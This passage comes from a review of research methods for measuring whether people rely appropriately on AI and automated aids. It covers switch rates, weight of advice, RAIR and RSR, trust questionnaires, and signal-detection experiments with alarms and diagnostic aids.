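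The switch rate misses reliance that doesn't change a person's answer. If a doctor plans to order a second scan but decides not to because the program agrees with her diagnosis, she has relied on the program without switching. The rate also does not distinguish switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones.

### Asking for an answer before the advice

Measuring a switch rate requires knowing what the participant would answer without the advice, so in most experiments the participant answers, sees the advice and answers again. Decision scientists call this the *judge-advisor system*, and *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* contrasts it with designs that show advice immediately, on demand or after a delay. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used some version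 of the judge-advisor system.

People may treat advice differently once they have committed to an answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, designs that did not show the AI's advice immediately could reduce over-reliance, but they also made under-reliance more likely, because people rejected correct advice or never saw it. Overall performance stayed about the same. An experiment that asks people to answer before seeing the advice may therefore underestimate how often they would follow an aid that shows its advice from the start, as many everyday aids do.

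Researchers also use the same names for different quantities. For *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues showed 42 students videos of an automated car approaching a hazard. Each video paused before the car reacted, and the student said whether she would like to take over. She could change her answer after seeing what the car did. Ayoub and colleagues calculated agreement from her first answer. A student who never took over would therefore have 95% agreement with a car that failed in one video out of 20 and 70% with a car that failed in six, though she behaved the same way with both. They also divided switches by all videos instead of by initial disagreements, which would give the woman in the example a switch rate of 19% instead of 50%. Because the students had already watched the car succeed or crash,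 their switches reflect hindsight as well as trust.

### Weight of advice and delegation

Where the answer is a quantity, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The *weight of advice* measures how far they go:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If a nurse expects a patient to stay 10 days, a program predicts 20 and she settles on 13, she has moved 3 of the 10 days toward the program's prediction, so the weight she gives its advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. When neither source is biased and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is easy to calculate: it is the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. A nurse whose typical error is twice as large as the program's should then give its advice a weight of 0.8.

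The measure works poorly when the first answer is close to the advice. If the nurse starts at 19 days, sees the prediction of 20 and ends at 17, her weight is −2. If she starts at 20, the formula divides by zero. Averages can also mislead, because a group mean of 0.5 could come from people who all move halfway to the advice or from a group in which half ignore it and half adopt it fully.

*Delegation* means handing over part of a job before seeing how the aid does it. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) designed a game to measure it in *Quantifying Calibration*. Shapes travel down a conveyor belt, and the player decides what share of the sorting, from none to all, to give to a robot called Otto. The belt speed is set so that the player alone sorts 80% of the shapes. Otto sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of them, depending on the round. The game pauses after every 20 shapes for the player to report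 how much they trust Otto.

Delegation and capability both run from 0 to 100% here, but a player whose delegation matches Otto's capability is not necessarily calibrated, because matching can be a poor strategy. Suppose a player never sorts a shape wrongly but can handle only 80 in every 100. She should give Otto the 20 she would miss, whatever its capability. If Otto sorts half of what it receives, the pair then sorts 90 shapes. If she gives Otto half the shapes because it is 50% capable, the pair sorts 75, fewer than she would sort alone. The share people delegate depends on how busy they are as well as how good they think the aid is.

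### Right and wrong advice

None of these measures shows whether people follow advice in the right cases. Schemmer and colleagues, in a 2023 paper that many later experiments build on, define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. They look only at cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. That leaves four outcomes, shown here with the numbers from the example.

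| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance | 7 |

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates the two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues built from these outcomes. *Relative AI reliance*, or RAIR, is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the advice was right:

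RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance).

*Relative self-reliance*, or RSR, is the share of right first answers that people kept when the advice was wrong:

RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance).

RAIR and RSR are both 50% in the example. If she switched three quarters of the time, still at random, her RAIR would rise to 75% and her RSR would fall to 25%. For anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad, the two ratios add up to 100% on average, however often they switch. A higher total is evidence that the person can tell the difference. In signal detection theory, RAIR is a hit rate and 1 − RSR is a false alarm rate, so a person's sensitivity to the quality of advice is z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR).

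A rise in one ratio alone is therefore weak evidence that people have become better at using an aid. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that RAIR was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher when an AI's explanations included examples than when they pointed only to features of the case. But RSR was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation, so examples probably made people more willing to follow the AI in general. In the same experiment, participants of high ability scored higher on both ratios in complex cases than in simple ones, which suggests they were better at telling good advice from bad in the complex cases.

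*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a single score for appropriate reliance can rise without people getting better at spotting the AI's errors. Adding explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. Explanations made people more willing to follow the AI by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. If advice is right more often than not, following it more often will raise the overall score.

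The ratios can also rest on few cases. With 20 questions per person and the accuracies in the example, each participant would have about three chances to reject wrong advice when her own answer was right. One lapse would then lower her RSR by a third.

### One set of answers, several scores

*A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) reports that researchers in this field lack clear guidance and face several inconsistent definitions and measures. For example, Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that take what they call the traditional view, in which following wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance, whatever the person first thought. Another ten use the outcomes defined by Schemmer and colleagues. The other two use a "dominance" view, based on whether the technology's influence did good or harm.

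Under these views, the same event can have opposite labels. Suppose a person starts with the wrong answer, receives correct advice and takes it. This is appropriate reliance under the traditional view and "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view. If the person and the aid start with the same wrong answer and she keeps it, this is over-reliance under the traditional view, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case because the advice changed nothing.

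A measure's denominator matters as much as its name. The next table shows three ways to score the woman in the example. The first row follows the traditional view, the second uses the outcomes of Schemmer and colleagues, and the third uses formulas from the appendix to the review.

| What the score counts | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Errors as a share of all wrong advice, or of all right advice | 65% | 15% |
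| Errors as a share of the cases in which only one of person and aid was right at first | 50% | 50% |
| The same errors as a share of all initial disagreements | 18% | 32% |

Her main fault is following the aid too much in the first row and too little in the third. A reader who compared two experiments without checking the formulas could mistake this contrast for a difference between their participants.

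The measures in all three rows also score a choice by its outcome, so they penalise people who rationally follow a good aid when it is wrong. The aid in the example is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, so someone with no other information about the cases should follow it in all of them. By that standard the woman under-relies, and none of the over-reliance scores measures excessive reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead compares people's performance with the best they could achieve by combining their own predictions with the AI's.

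The 22 studies in the review have little else in common. Sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 some version of over-reliance and only eight under-reliance, while ten report RAIR and nine RSR. Agreement and switch rates appear in eight studies each. Twenty studies recruited novices, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. The review's appendix also mistakenly inverts the formula for weight of advice, so the nurse who moved from 10 days to 13 would score 3.3, and would score higher if she had moved less.

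### Inferring reliance without a first answer

If advice is on the screen from the start, researchers can't observe people switching answers. Tejeda and colleagues (2022) estimated the switch rate for this case. They asked 60 people to classify objects in distorted pictures into 16 categories. In three quarters of the trials, an AI's suggestions appeared beside the picture, and in the rest people worked alone.

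The unaided trials provide estimates of how able each person is and how hard each picture is. From these, a statistical model predicts the probability θ that a given person would have named a given picture correctly without help. When the AI is right, the chance that the person's answer matches it is

θ + (1 − θ) × α,

where α is the probability of switching after a disagreement. Suppose someone would name 60% of such pictures correctly alone but matches the AI on 80% of them. The extra 20 points come from the 40% of pictures that she would have got wrong, so her α is one half. The full model treats wrong advice in a similar way, and lets α vary with the person's confidence, the confidence the AI displays and which of three AIs, of different accuracy, the person works with.

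Tejeda and colleagues then gave the task to 75 other people in the judge-advisor form, in which people answer before seeing the advice, so switches are visible. The results resembled the pattern they had inferred, with people taking advice more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate. Final accuracy with the three AIs was 57%, 62% and 68% when the advice appeared from the start, and 56%, 61% and 65% when people answered first. Asking for a first answer seems to have changed little in this task, unlike in the face-matching one.

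They also compared people's switching with every possible pattern of switching given the same unaided answers. People's average pattern ranked in or near the top 10% for accuracy. That is a good result, but many of the possible patterns are foolish, such as following the AI only when it is unsure, and a high rank does not show how much more accurate people could have been. The conditions also favoured the participants, who were classifying everyday objects, which most people can do well, and learned the right answer after every picture.

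The method assumes that people would have formed the same first impression whether or not advice was on the screen. If someone glances at the AI's suggestion and barely looks at the picture, she has no first answer to abandon, and α summarises her behaviour instead of giving the probability of a mental event. Boidot, who has extended the model and applied it to the same data, argues that its description of reliance still needs refinement to explain some unexpected results.

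### What trust questionnaires ask

Questionnaires cost less than the methods above and address the attitude directly. The scale that Ayoub and colleagues gave to their students after each test video has six statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Two of them are "I trust the automation in this situation" and "I would have performed better than the AV in this situation", where AV stands for automated vehicle. The other four concern whether the car drives well enough for the person to do something else, whether the situation was risky, whether the car's judgment was unsafe and whether it reacted appropriately.

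Only some of these statements are about the car alone. A driver can agree that a situation was risky and still think the car handled it perfectly, and a racing driver might believe she would have done better than a very good car. A total score therefore combines drivers' opinions of the car with their opinions of the situation and of their own skill.

Other scales measure a general readiness to trust a technology, often before people have used it. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to establish which scores on one such scale are too high or too low. The scale's nine items cover whether a system seems competent, whether it seems to act in the user's interest, how risky it seems and whether laws and other safeguards back it. Between 2023 and 2025, 711 people watched a short video about police use of facial recognition and 227 watched one about paying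 by face. They filled in the scale, then chose one of seven answers to the question "How would you describe your trust in [system]?", from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it".

Beltrão and colleagues used the answers to divide the scale into bands. They treat complete trust as possible overtrust and the lowest answers as undertrust, on the general principle that trust should be moderate to high. But they did not measure how often either system recognises the right face, so the bands show which words people attach to each score but not which scores are correct.

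A trust rating, such as 5 out of 7, has no optimal value unless it is tied to a probability or an action. If a person says that an aid will be right in 70 of the next 100 cases, anyone can check her claim by counting, and the payoffs determine what she should do given that belief. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise a simulated robot that picks objects from grocery shelves. Letting the robot try earned 3 points if it succeeded and lost 4 if it failed, while interrupting it earned nothing. A supervisor should therefore let it try whenever she thinks its chance of success is above 4/7, or about 57%. If she puts the chance at 70% and interrupts, her action contradicts her belief.

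Mangalindan and colleagues also estimated trust from behaviour. Their model treats each supervisor's trust as an unobserved state, either high or low, and infers it from her interruptions, the robot's successes and failures, and the difficulty of each pick. The estimates corresponded to the trust people reported. This comparison is essential because trust inferred from interruptions alone would only relabel the interruptions.

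### How well scores predict behaviour

People who report more trust in automation do not necessarily rely on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that had correlated the two and found that the correlation across people was, on average, quite low. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot reliably stand in for a behavioural measure of reliance.

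In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, and at 0.26 with how often they used its explanations. The first correlation is among the stronger results, but it accounts for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed advice. If both quantities follow bell curves, a participant who rated their reliance above the median has about a 64% chance of following advice more often than the median participant, compared with 50% if the ratings were unrelated to behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported less reliance.

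Whether trust correlates with behaviour also depends on the type of reliance measured. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* measured people's trust in an alarm system during training and their behaviour afterwards. Trust correlated at 0.31 with reliance on silence (how far people followed the system's "let pass" cue) but did not correlate with compliance (how far they followed its alarms). A study that recorded only compliance would have found no link between trust and behaviour.

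Part of the weakness may lie in the ratings, since two measures of trust do not always agree. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) compared people's average trust ratings during a task with their scores on a trust questionnaire afterwards. The correlation was 0.40 among people who worked with a robot and −0.11, indistinguishable from zero, among those who worked with an AI. If two ratings of the same partner by the same person are unrelated, at least one of them is unlikely to predict behaviour well.

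Trust and behaviour can also respond differently to the same change. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people followed the aid more when it became more reliable and less when it became less reliable, but their trust ratings did not change. In Ayoub and colleagues' study, by contrast, students' trust ratings quickly adjusted to the car's accuracy, but their choices about taking over still depended on whether the first ten videos had shown only successes or only failures. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, describe an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which trust and reliance both fell after the AI made errors, but reliance fell less. Fike and colleagues looked at only six studies, most of which measured attitudes or intentions rather than what people did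 after an error.

These results fit Lee and See's view that trust is only one influence on reliance, but they do not show that trust has no effect. A correlation across people measures whether more trusting people rely more on an aid than less trusting people do. It can be near zero even if each person would rely less on an aid they had come to distrust. Still, a change in trust scores is poor evidence of a change in reliance.

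### Saying one thing about AI and doing another

Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that, in surveys, many software developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but adopt them anyway. They criticise research that treats a high rate of accepted suggestions as trust, some of it by employees of companies that sell such tools. Lee and See warned against this confusion of attitude with behaviour.

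A developer can be rational to use a tool she distrusts, just as a nurse can be rational to run to every doubtful cardiac-arrest alarm. Suppose she expects 40% of an assistant's suggestions to be wrong. If she can tell in a minute whether a suggestion is wrong, and would need five minutes to write the code herself, asking the assistant first takes three minutes on average instead of five. Using a tool she distrusts becomes worrying if she accepts its output without checking and a mistake would be serious. A survey would therefore need to ask about use, expected accuracy, checking and stakes for the same task. If the questions are about "AI" in general, people may think of a chatbot when they report their use and of a news story when they report their distrust.

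Some surveys measure people's attitudes but have no behaviour to compare them with. Ayoub and colleagues cite a survey by the American motoring organisation AAA in which three out of four Americans did not trust fully automated vehicles. Most drivers at the time had no such vehicle, so they could not choose whether to rely on one. The people who watched Beltrão and colleagues' videos were also judging a hypothetical system.

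Even careful answers about how people use AI leave out information needed to calculate over-reliance. People cannot report errors they failed to notice, and they rarely know how often they would have reached the same answer alone. Without knowing that, it is misleading to treat agreement with the AI as reliance on it. Someone who says she never checks may be careless, or she may use AI only where mistakes have no consequences. Usage logs don't depend on memory, but they also leave out necessary information. GitHub claimed in February 2023 that its assistant Copilot was behind an average of 46% of developers' code, but this figure does not show how much of that code the developers had read or would have written the same way themselves.

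## Experiments with alarms and diagnostic aids

Laboratory researchers can set how often a signal occurs, how often the aid is right and the penalty for each mistake, all of which surveys and usage logs leave out. They can then calculate optimal reliance exactly and compare it with what people do. The simplest experiments give people an alarm and little or no other evidence.

### Answering alarms as often as they are true

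Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had 138 students work at a demanding coordination task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly three quarters of the alarms when 75% were true and a quarter when 25% were true. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

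People who match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true make more mistakes than they need to. Suppose 75 alarms in 100 are true, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. A person who answers 75 of the 100 at random will answer about 56 of the true ones and ignore about 6 of the false ones, so she is right 62.5% of the time. If she answered every alarm, she would be right 75% of the time. If only 25 in 100 are true, the percentages are the same, but the better policy is to ignore every alarm. Matching can be far worse when the stakes are unequal. If 25 alarms in 100 are true and a miss does ten units of harm to a false alarm's one, answering every alarm does 75 units of harm and matching does about 206.

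The share of alarms the students answered was close to the share that were true. They may have left some alarms unanswered because the main task was probably harder to leave at some moments than at others, or because the alarms differed in urgency, but neither reason explains why the two shares were close.

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes an airport scanner whose alarms are true 16% of the time. It concludes that, leaving costs aside, the security officer needs to check only 16 bags for every 100 alarms. This is mistaken because she doesn't know which 16 bags contain threats. If she picks 16 at random, she will find, on average, two or three of the 16 threats.

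In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016), people kept matching even when they had money at stake and when the outcomes contained no pattern they could exploit. Yet many matchers rated always choosing the likelier option as the better strategy once someone described it to them. Matchers also scored lower than maximisers on the cognitive reflection test, which measures how readily people question a first, intuitive answer. Many people seem to match because the better strategy does not occur to them.

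Group averages can also make people look like matchers when few of them are. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, asked 41 students to keep a drifting circle centred on a screen while an aid warned of people in drone photographs. Seventy per cent of its alarms were true. Over the last 25 trials, the students reported a threat without looking at the photographs after 54% of alarms on average, which resembles a rough sort of matching. But 31 of the 41 students did this either after more than 90% of alarms or after fewer than 10%, with about as many at one extreme as at the other. (Those who seldom did it were not necessarily ignoring the alarms, since they could look at the photographs before deciding.)

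The same problem affects pooled data. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined 22 studies in which people used an aid while doing another task. For every ten-percentage-point rise in an aid's positive predictive value, people followed about 7.4 points more of its alarms without checking. For every ten-point rise in negative predictive value, they relied on its silence without checking 8.9 points more often. Both increases would be ten points if people matched their reliance exactly to the aid's predictive value, but a gradual rise could also come from people who each follow all alarms or none and switch between the two at different levels of reliability.

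Schuler also describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, set in a simulated chemical plant, in which between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When participants couldn't check the alarms, most either followed at least 90% of them or ignored at least 90%. They ignored most alarms only when half or fewer were true. A rational agent would do the same if wrongly following an alarm and wrongly ignoring one were equally bad. Differences in payoffs, workload or practice may explain why Bliss and colleagues' students behaved differently, but it isn't clear from these results which.

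People can also respond to nearly every alarm when checking takes little time. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had 60 students steer a simulated drill, which earned 3 minerals a second, while an alarm signalled when a cart in a hidden window was ready. Dispatching a ready cart earned 100 minerals. The four versions of the alarm had the same sensitivity but ranged from 67% hits and 3% false alarms to 91% hits and 15% false alarms. Students opened the window after about 97% of alarms with every version. Zuniga and colleagues infer that the students paid no attention to the kinds of error the alarm made, but a rational agent who kept close track of the false alarms would also have opened the window nearly every time. A two-second look meant forgoing 6 minerals, so it was worth taking whenever the chance of a ready cart was above 6%.

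### Criteria that move too little

Under the contingent criterion model, people who have their own evidence should use a lenient criterion after an alarm and a strict one after silence. People shift their criteria in these directions, but by less than the model prescribes. Bartlett and McCarley cite several earlier studies for this finding, including Meyer (2001) and Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009).

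Wang and colleagues had participants use an aid to tell friends from enemies in simulated combat. According to Du and colleagues, the aid was never wrong when it identified a soldier as friendly, but a soldier it labelled "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. The best response was therefore for participants to accept every "friendly" label and weigh every "unknown" label against what they could see.

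Psychologists had already seen this reluctance in tasks without aids. When signals become more common, or misses more serious, people lower their criterion by less than the change warrants. This is called *sluggish beta*, after the symbol for the criterion expressed as a likelihood ratio. It shows the direction of people's errors with an aid, but not how much accuracy they lose.

### The dot-colour task

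Bartlett and McCarley set out to measure that loss. Their participants, mostly students in their early twenties, looked at squares of blue and orange dots and decided which colour was more common. In a mostly blue picture, each dot had a 52% chance of being blue. A cover story presented the pictures as samples of a fictional mineral with two strains.

Bartlett and McCarley ran three versions of an experiment in which each person judged 100 pictures alone and 100 with an aid, after practising both ways. Each version had about 36 new people in the analysis. The aid had a d' of 3 and was right 93% of the time, and the instructions included that percentage. Its answer appeared before the picture. After each response, the screen showed whether the person had been right. In the first and third experiments, the aid gave its answer with a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14".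 In the second, it gave only the colour. The third added a running score, with five points for a right answer and five off for a wrong one.

The optimum in this task can be calculated exactly. The software drew the aid's readings without using the dots in each picture, so the aid's errors were independent of the participant's, given the true colour. The two colours were equally important, and nobody had to guess how accurate the aid was.

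Bartlett and McCarley compared people's results with seven models of how a person and an aid might reach a joint answer. The right-hand column shows how far each model's predicted d' was above or below people's actual d', pooled across the three experiments.

| Model | How the joint answer comes about | Predicted minus observed d' |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average the two readings, weighted by sensitivity | +1.00 |
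| Uniform weighting | Average the two readings equally | +0.92 |
| Best contingent criterion | Shift one's criterion by the right amount after each message | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answer "blue" only if both judge it blue | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Leave every answer to whichever is more sensitive | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follow the aid with a probability of 93%, otherwise oneself | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settle each disagreement at random | −0.27 |

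The aid raised people's d' by 0.54 on average, from roughly 2.2 to 2.7, and the share of pictures they got right from about 84% to 90%. But they would have been right 93% of the time if they had always followed the aid. A person of average ability with the best criteria would have reached about 95%, and one who also made full use of the aid's numbers about 97%.

Probability matching came closest to people's sensitivity, but their responses to each message, taken separately, show that they were not matching. The model predicts a criterion near −1.9 after the aid answers "orange" and +1.9 after it answers "blue", on a scale where zero means no bias. Participants' criteria were only about 0.6 from zero in either direction, and the best values were about 1.2 from zero.

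The next table translates these criteria into behaviour, for a person with a d' of 2.2.

| | Rejects the aid's right answers | Rejects the aid's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability matching | 1% | 6% |
| Best criteria | 1% | 46% |
| Criteria estimated from the data | 5% | 70% |

A matcher accepts nearly all of the aid's advice, including its mistakes. The participants' criteria imply that they rejected most of the mistakes, but also more of the correct advice than a matcher would. The aid gives 13 right answers for every wrong one, so the accuracy lost by rejecting an extra 4% of the right answers nearly cancels the accuracy gained by rejecting an extra 64% of the wrong ones. Two very different habits can therefore produce similar values of d', which takes no account of which message the person was responding to. Bartlett and McCarley recommend the matching model for roughly predicting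 a team's performance, not for describing how people decide.

The participants' main fault was overruling the aid too readily. The aid was right 93% of the time, so a person should overrule it only if her own evidence favours the other colour by more than 13 to 1. The estimated criteria imply that participants overruled it at about 3.5 to 1.

Bartlett and McCarley then fitted models whose parameters could vary from person to person. Two did about equally well, differing by one point out of more than 2,370 on a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. In the first, the sluggish-criterion model, people move their criterion but not far enough. In the second, each person follows the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, whatever they have seen. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the first model because the second fitted only if people's shares were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, with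 no common tendency.

In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) returned to the question with a task in which people judged numerical readings. Different groups did an easy and a hard version. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people, at random on each trial, either shifted their criterion too little or deferred to the aid outright. If that is right, people use an aid inefficiently in two separate ways, and training them to shift their criterion further would correct only one.

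### Better aids and harder tasks

People come closest to using an aid optimally when it is nearly worthless. In one study in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018), participants did the dot task with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Participants performed better with the two more accurate aids than with the 60% aid. But those with the 60% aid came closest to the best performance possible with their aid, because a rational person would also nearly ignore it.

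*Leaving money on the table* extends the pattern to task difficulty. It reports data from 127 people, in groups that differed in the reliability of their aid and the difficulty of their task. Performance was below the optimum throughout, and furthest below it when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. A rational person would rely more on the aid in both situations, but the participants did not rely on it enough.

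A calculation shows why this reduces accuracy so much. Suppose a person moves her criterion by 0.57 in the direction of the aid's message, however good the aid is and however hard the task. The dot-task participants moved theirs by about this much. The table gives the share of her answers that would be right. She has a d' of 2.2 in the first four rows and of 1 in the last.

| Aid's accuracy | Alone | With a fixed shift of 0.57 | With the best shift |
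|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86.4% | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| 85% | 86.4% | 91.5% | 91.8% |
| 93% | 86.4% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| 96% | 86.4% | 94.3% | 96.9% |
| 93%, harder task | 69.1% | 83.1% | 93.0% |

The same habit is over-reliance in the first row, where she would do slightly better without the aid, and under-reliance in the last three. With the 85% aid, it is almost exactly right. In the harder task she falls ten points short because her own evidence is so weak that she should follow the aid nearly every time. Real people adjust somewhat to an aid's quality, so the table exaggerates their rigidity. But it shows that whether someone relies on an aid too much or too little can depend on the aid and the task, with no change in the person.

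People seem to use an aid less efficiently when searching for an object than when judging colours. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of luggage, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their performance was closest to that of the coin-flip model, the least efficient model tested, which people in the dot task had outperformed. Three experiments varied when the aid gave its answer, how certain people could be about the target and how often there was a knife, but none of these changes made much difference.

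Earlier experiments had suggested that false alarms discourage reliance on an aid more than misses do, and Bartlett tested this in another simulated baggage task. Some people worked with an aid that tended towards false alarms and others with one that tended towards misses. Both aids were right 95% of the time. The false alarms hurt performance no more than the misses did.

### Graded confidence

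In the dot task, participants could gain a lot by using the number that accompanied each of the aid's answers. The aid's readings followed two bell curves three standard deviations apart, so "Orange 0.2" meant odds of only 1.8 to 1 that the picture was mostly orange, while "Orange 1" meant 20 to 1 and "Orange 2.14" more than 600 to 1. Participants knew only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, but they could still have adopted a simple rule, such as following the aid when the number was high and trusting their own eyes when it was low.

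People seem not to have used the numbers. The aid raised their d' by 0.48 in the first experiment, which had the numbers, and by 0.55 in the second, which did not. With groups this small, a modest benefit from the numbers could have gone undetected, but not one close to the full benefit available. Bartlett and McCarley doubt that the arithmetic was the obstacle, because weighting the two sources equally would have worked nearly as well as weighting them perfectly. They suggest instead that people were avoiding the effort of reading and remembering a number on every trial.

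Bartlett ran three further experiments to test whether performance had been poor just because the numbers were hard to interpret, and published them with McCarley as *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*. The aid's output was shown as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, words, or words combined with a position on the screen. Performance remained far below the optimum in every format.

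Results from other laboratories are mixed. Schuler describes an experiment that Sorkin and colleagues published in 1988, in which six students did thousands of trials with either a yes/no alarm or a four-level one. The extra levels helped only when the students' other task, following a target with a joystick, was difficult. In a 2017 study by Fletcher and colleagues, rings on a simulated sonar display showed how likely an object was to be a target. The rings changed people's bias and where they looked, but made them no better at telling targets from noise.

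People also do better with some statistics about an aid than with others. Du and colleagues had about 60 students detect threats in drone photographs while doing a tracking task. They gave one group the aid's predictive values, another its overall accuracy, and a third its hit rate and correct rejection rate. The third group relied on the aid less appropriately and earned fewer points than the other two, probably because a person who hears an alarm needs to know its positive predictive value, which few people can work out in their heads from the two rates and the base rate.

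### Feedback and incentives

In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort faulty products from sound ones by the length of bars on a screen. Half of the products were faulty. Without an aid, the students had an average d' of 1.79. Half of the students then worked with an aid that had a d' of 2.6, and the other half with one that had a d' of 1.05. During training, everyone saw whether their answers were right, but only half of each group continued to see this during the 200 main trials.

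| | Good aid (d' of 2.6) | Weak aid (d' of 1.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Team d' without feedback | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Team d' with feedback | 2.48 | 1.61 |
| Best possible team d' | about 2.9 | about 1.9 |

The last row is an addition, calculated from Meyer and Kuchar's formula for a person using a yes/no aid. With the good aid, students who got no feedback did not do significantly better than students working alone. Those who got feedback did considerably better, but still slightly worse than the aid by itself. The weak aid made students do worse than they could unaided, and feedback made no difference.

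Wiczorek and Meyer call the first problem disuse and the second misuse, but these labels seem too simple given the sizes of the criterion shifts. With the good aid, the best shift for a student of average sensitivity was about 1.2 in each direction. Students shifted by 0.6 to 0.8 without feedback and by 1.1 to 1.2 with it, so feedback nearly eliminated the shortfall. With the weak aid, the best shift was about 0.5, and students who got feedback shifted by 0.5 to 0.6. On average, they gave the weak aid almost exactly the right weight, yet they did worse than they had without an aid.

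The students either looked at the bars less carefully once they had the aid or applied its advice erratically. If a student followed the weak aid outright on about a quarter of trials and ignored it on the rest, the student's d' would fall to about 1.6, and the criterion would appear to shift by about 0.4. That fits Tikhomirov and colleagues' finding that people sometimes defer without regard to their own evidence. People can therefore rely on an aid the right amount on average and still do worse because they follow it in the wrong cases, a loss that the average doesn't show.

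Wiczorek and Meyer had expected people to rely on an aid when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, but the ratings gave this idea little support. Students with more self-confidence did not rely on the aid any less, and those with the weak aid used it even though they trusted it less than themselves. On a five-point scale, students rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.48 and their trust in the good aid at 3.35, although the aid performed much better than they did.

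Their alternative explanation is that people treat the aid as a colleague and feel that each team member should contribute. They cite an experiment on advice between people, in which experts accepted about 20% of the advice they got from novices, and novices accepted no more than about 40% of the advice they were offered. If people split the work out of fairness, they will give a poor aid too much weight and a good one too little, which is the pattern in the data. But this experiment did not measure any such sense of fairness, and people would also underuse the good aid if they were simply reluctant to move their criterion very far.

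Feedback alone isn't enough, because participants in the dot task saw whether they were right after every trial and still fell well short of the optimum. Showing them a running score also did little. The gain from the aid was 0.58 with the score and 0.48 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the points in that experiment were worth nothing, since everyone got ten Australian dollars whatever they scored. Wiczorek and Meyer's students could win one of four prizes of about $28, and each point was a ticket in the draw. Both incentives are weak. The calculated optimum assumes that paying attention takes no effort, but a person who takes her own effort into account might rationally decide not to bother with the aid's numbers for worthless points.

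### Expertise, stakes and other work

Most participants in these experiments were students who spent an hour or less on an unfamiliar task. Wiczorek and Meyer acknowledge that real operators have far more training and know their equipment well. Expertise changes optimal reliance as well as behaviour. A radiologist with a high d' of her own loses less by underusing an aid than a student does (the last row of the table of fixed shifts shows the reverse case). Her losses may therefore differ in size from the students', even if she moves her criterion just as sluggishly.

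Base rates also differ. Half of the cases in Wiczorek and Meyer's task were signals, whereas knives in luggage and tumours on scans are rare. When signals are rare, an operator gets few true alarms from which to learn the consequences of a miss. The baggage-screening experiments varied how often a knife appeared and found similar performance, which is somewhat reassuring, but a laboratory session cannot reproduce years of alarms that are nearly all false.

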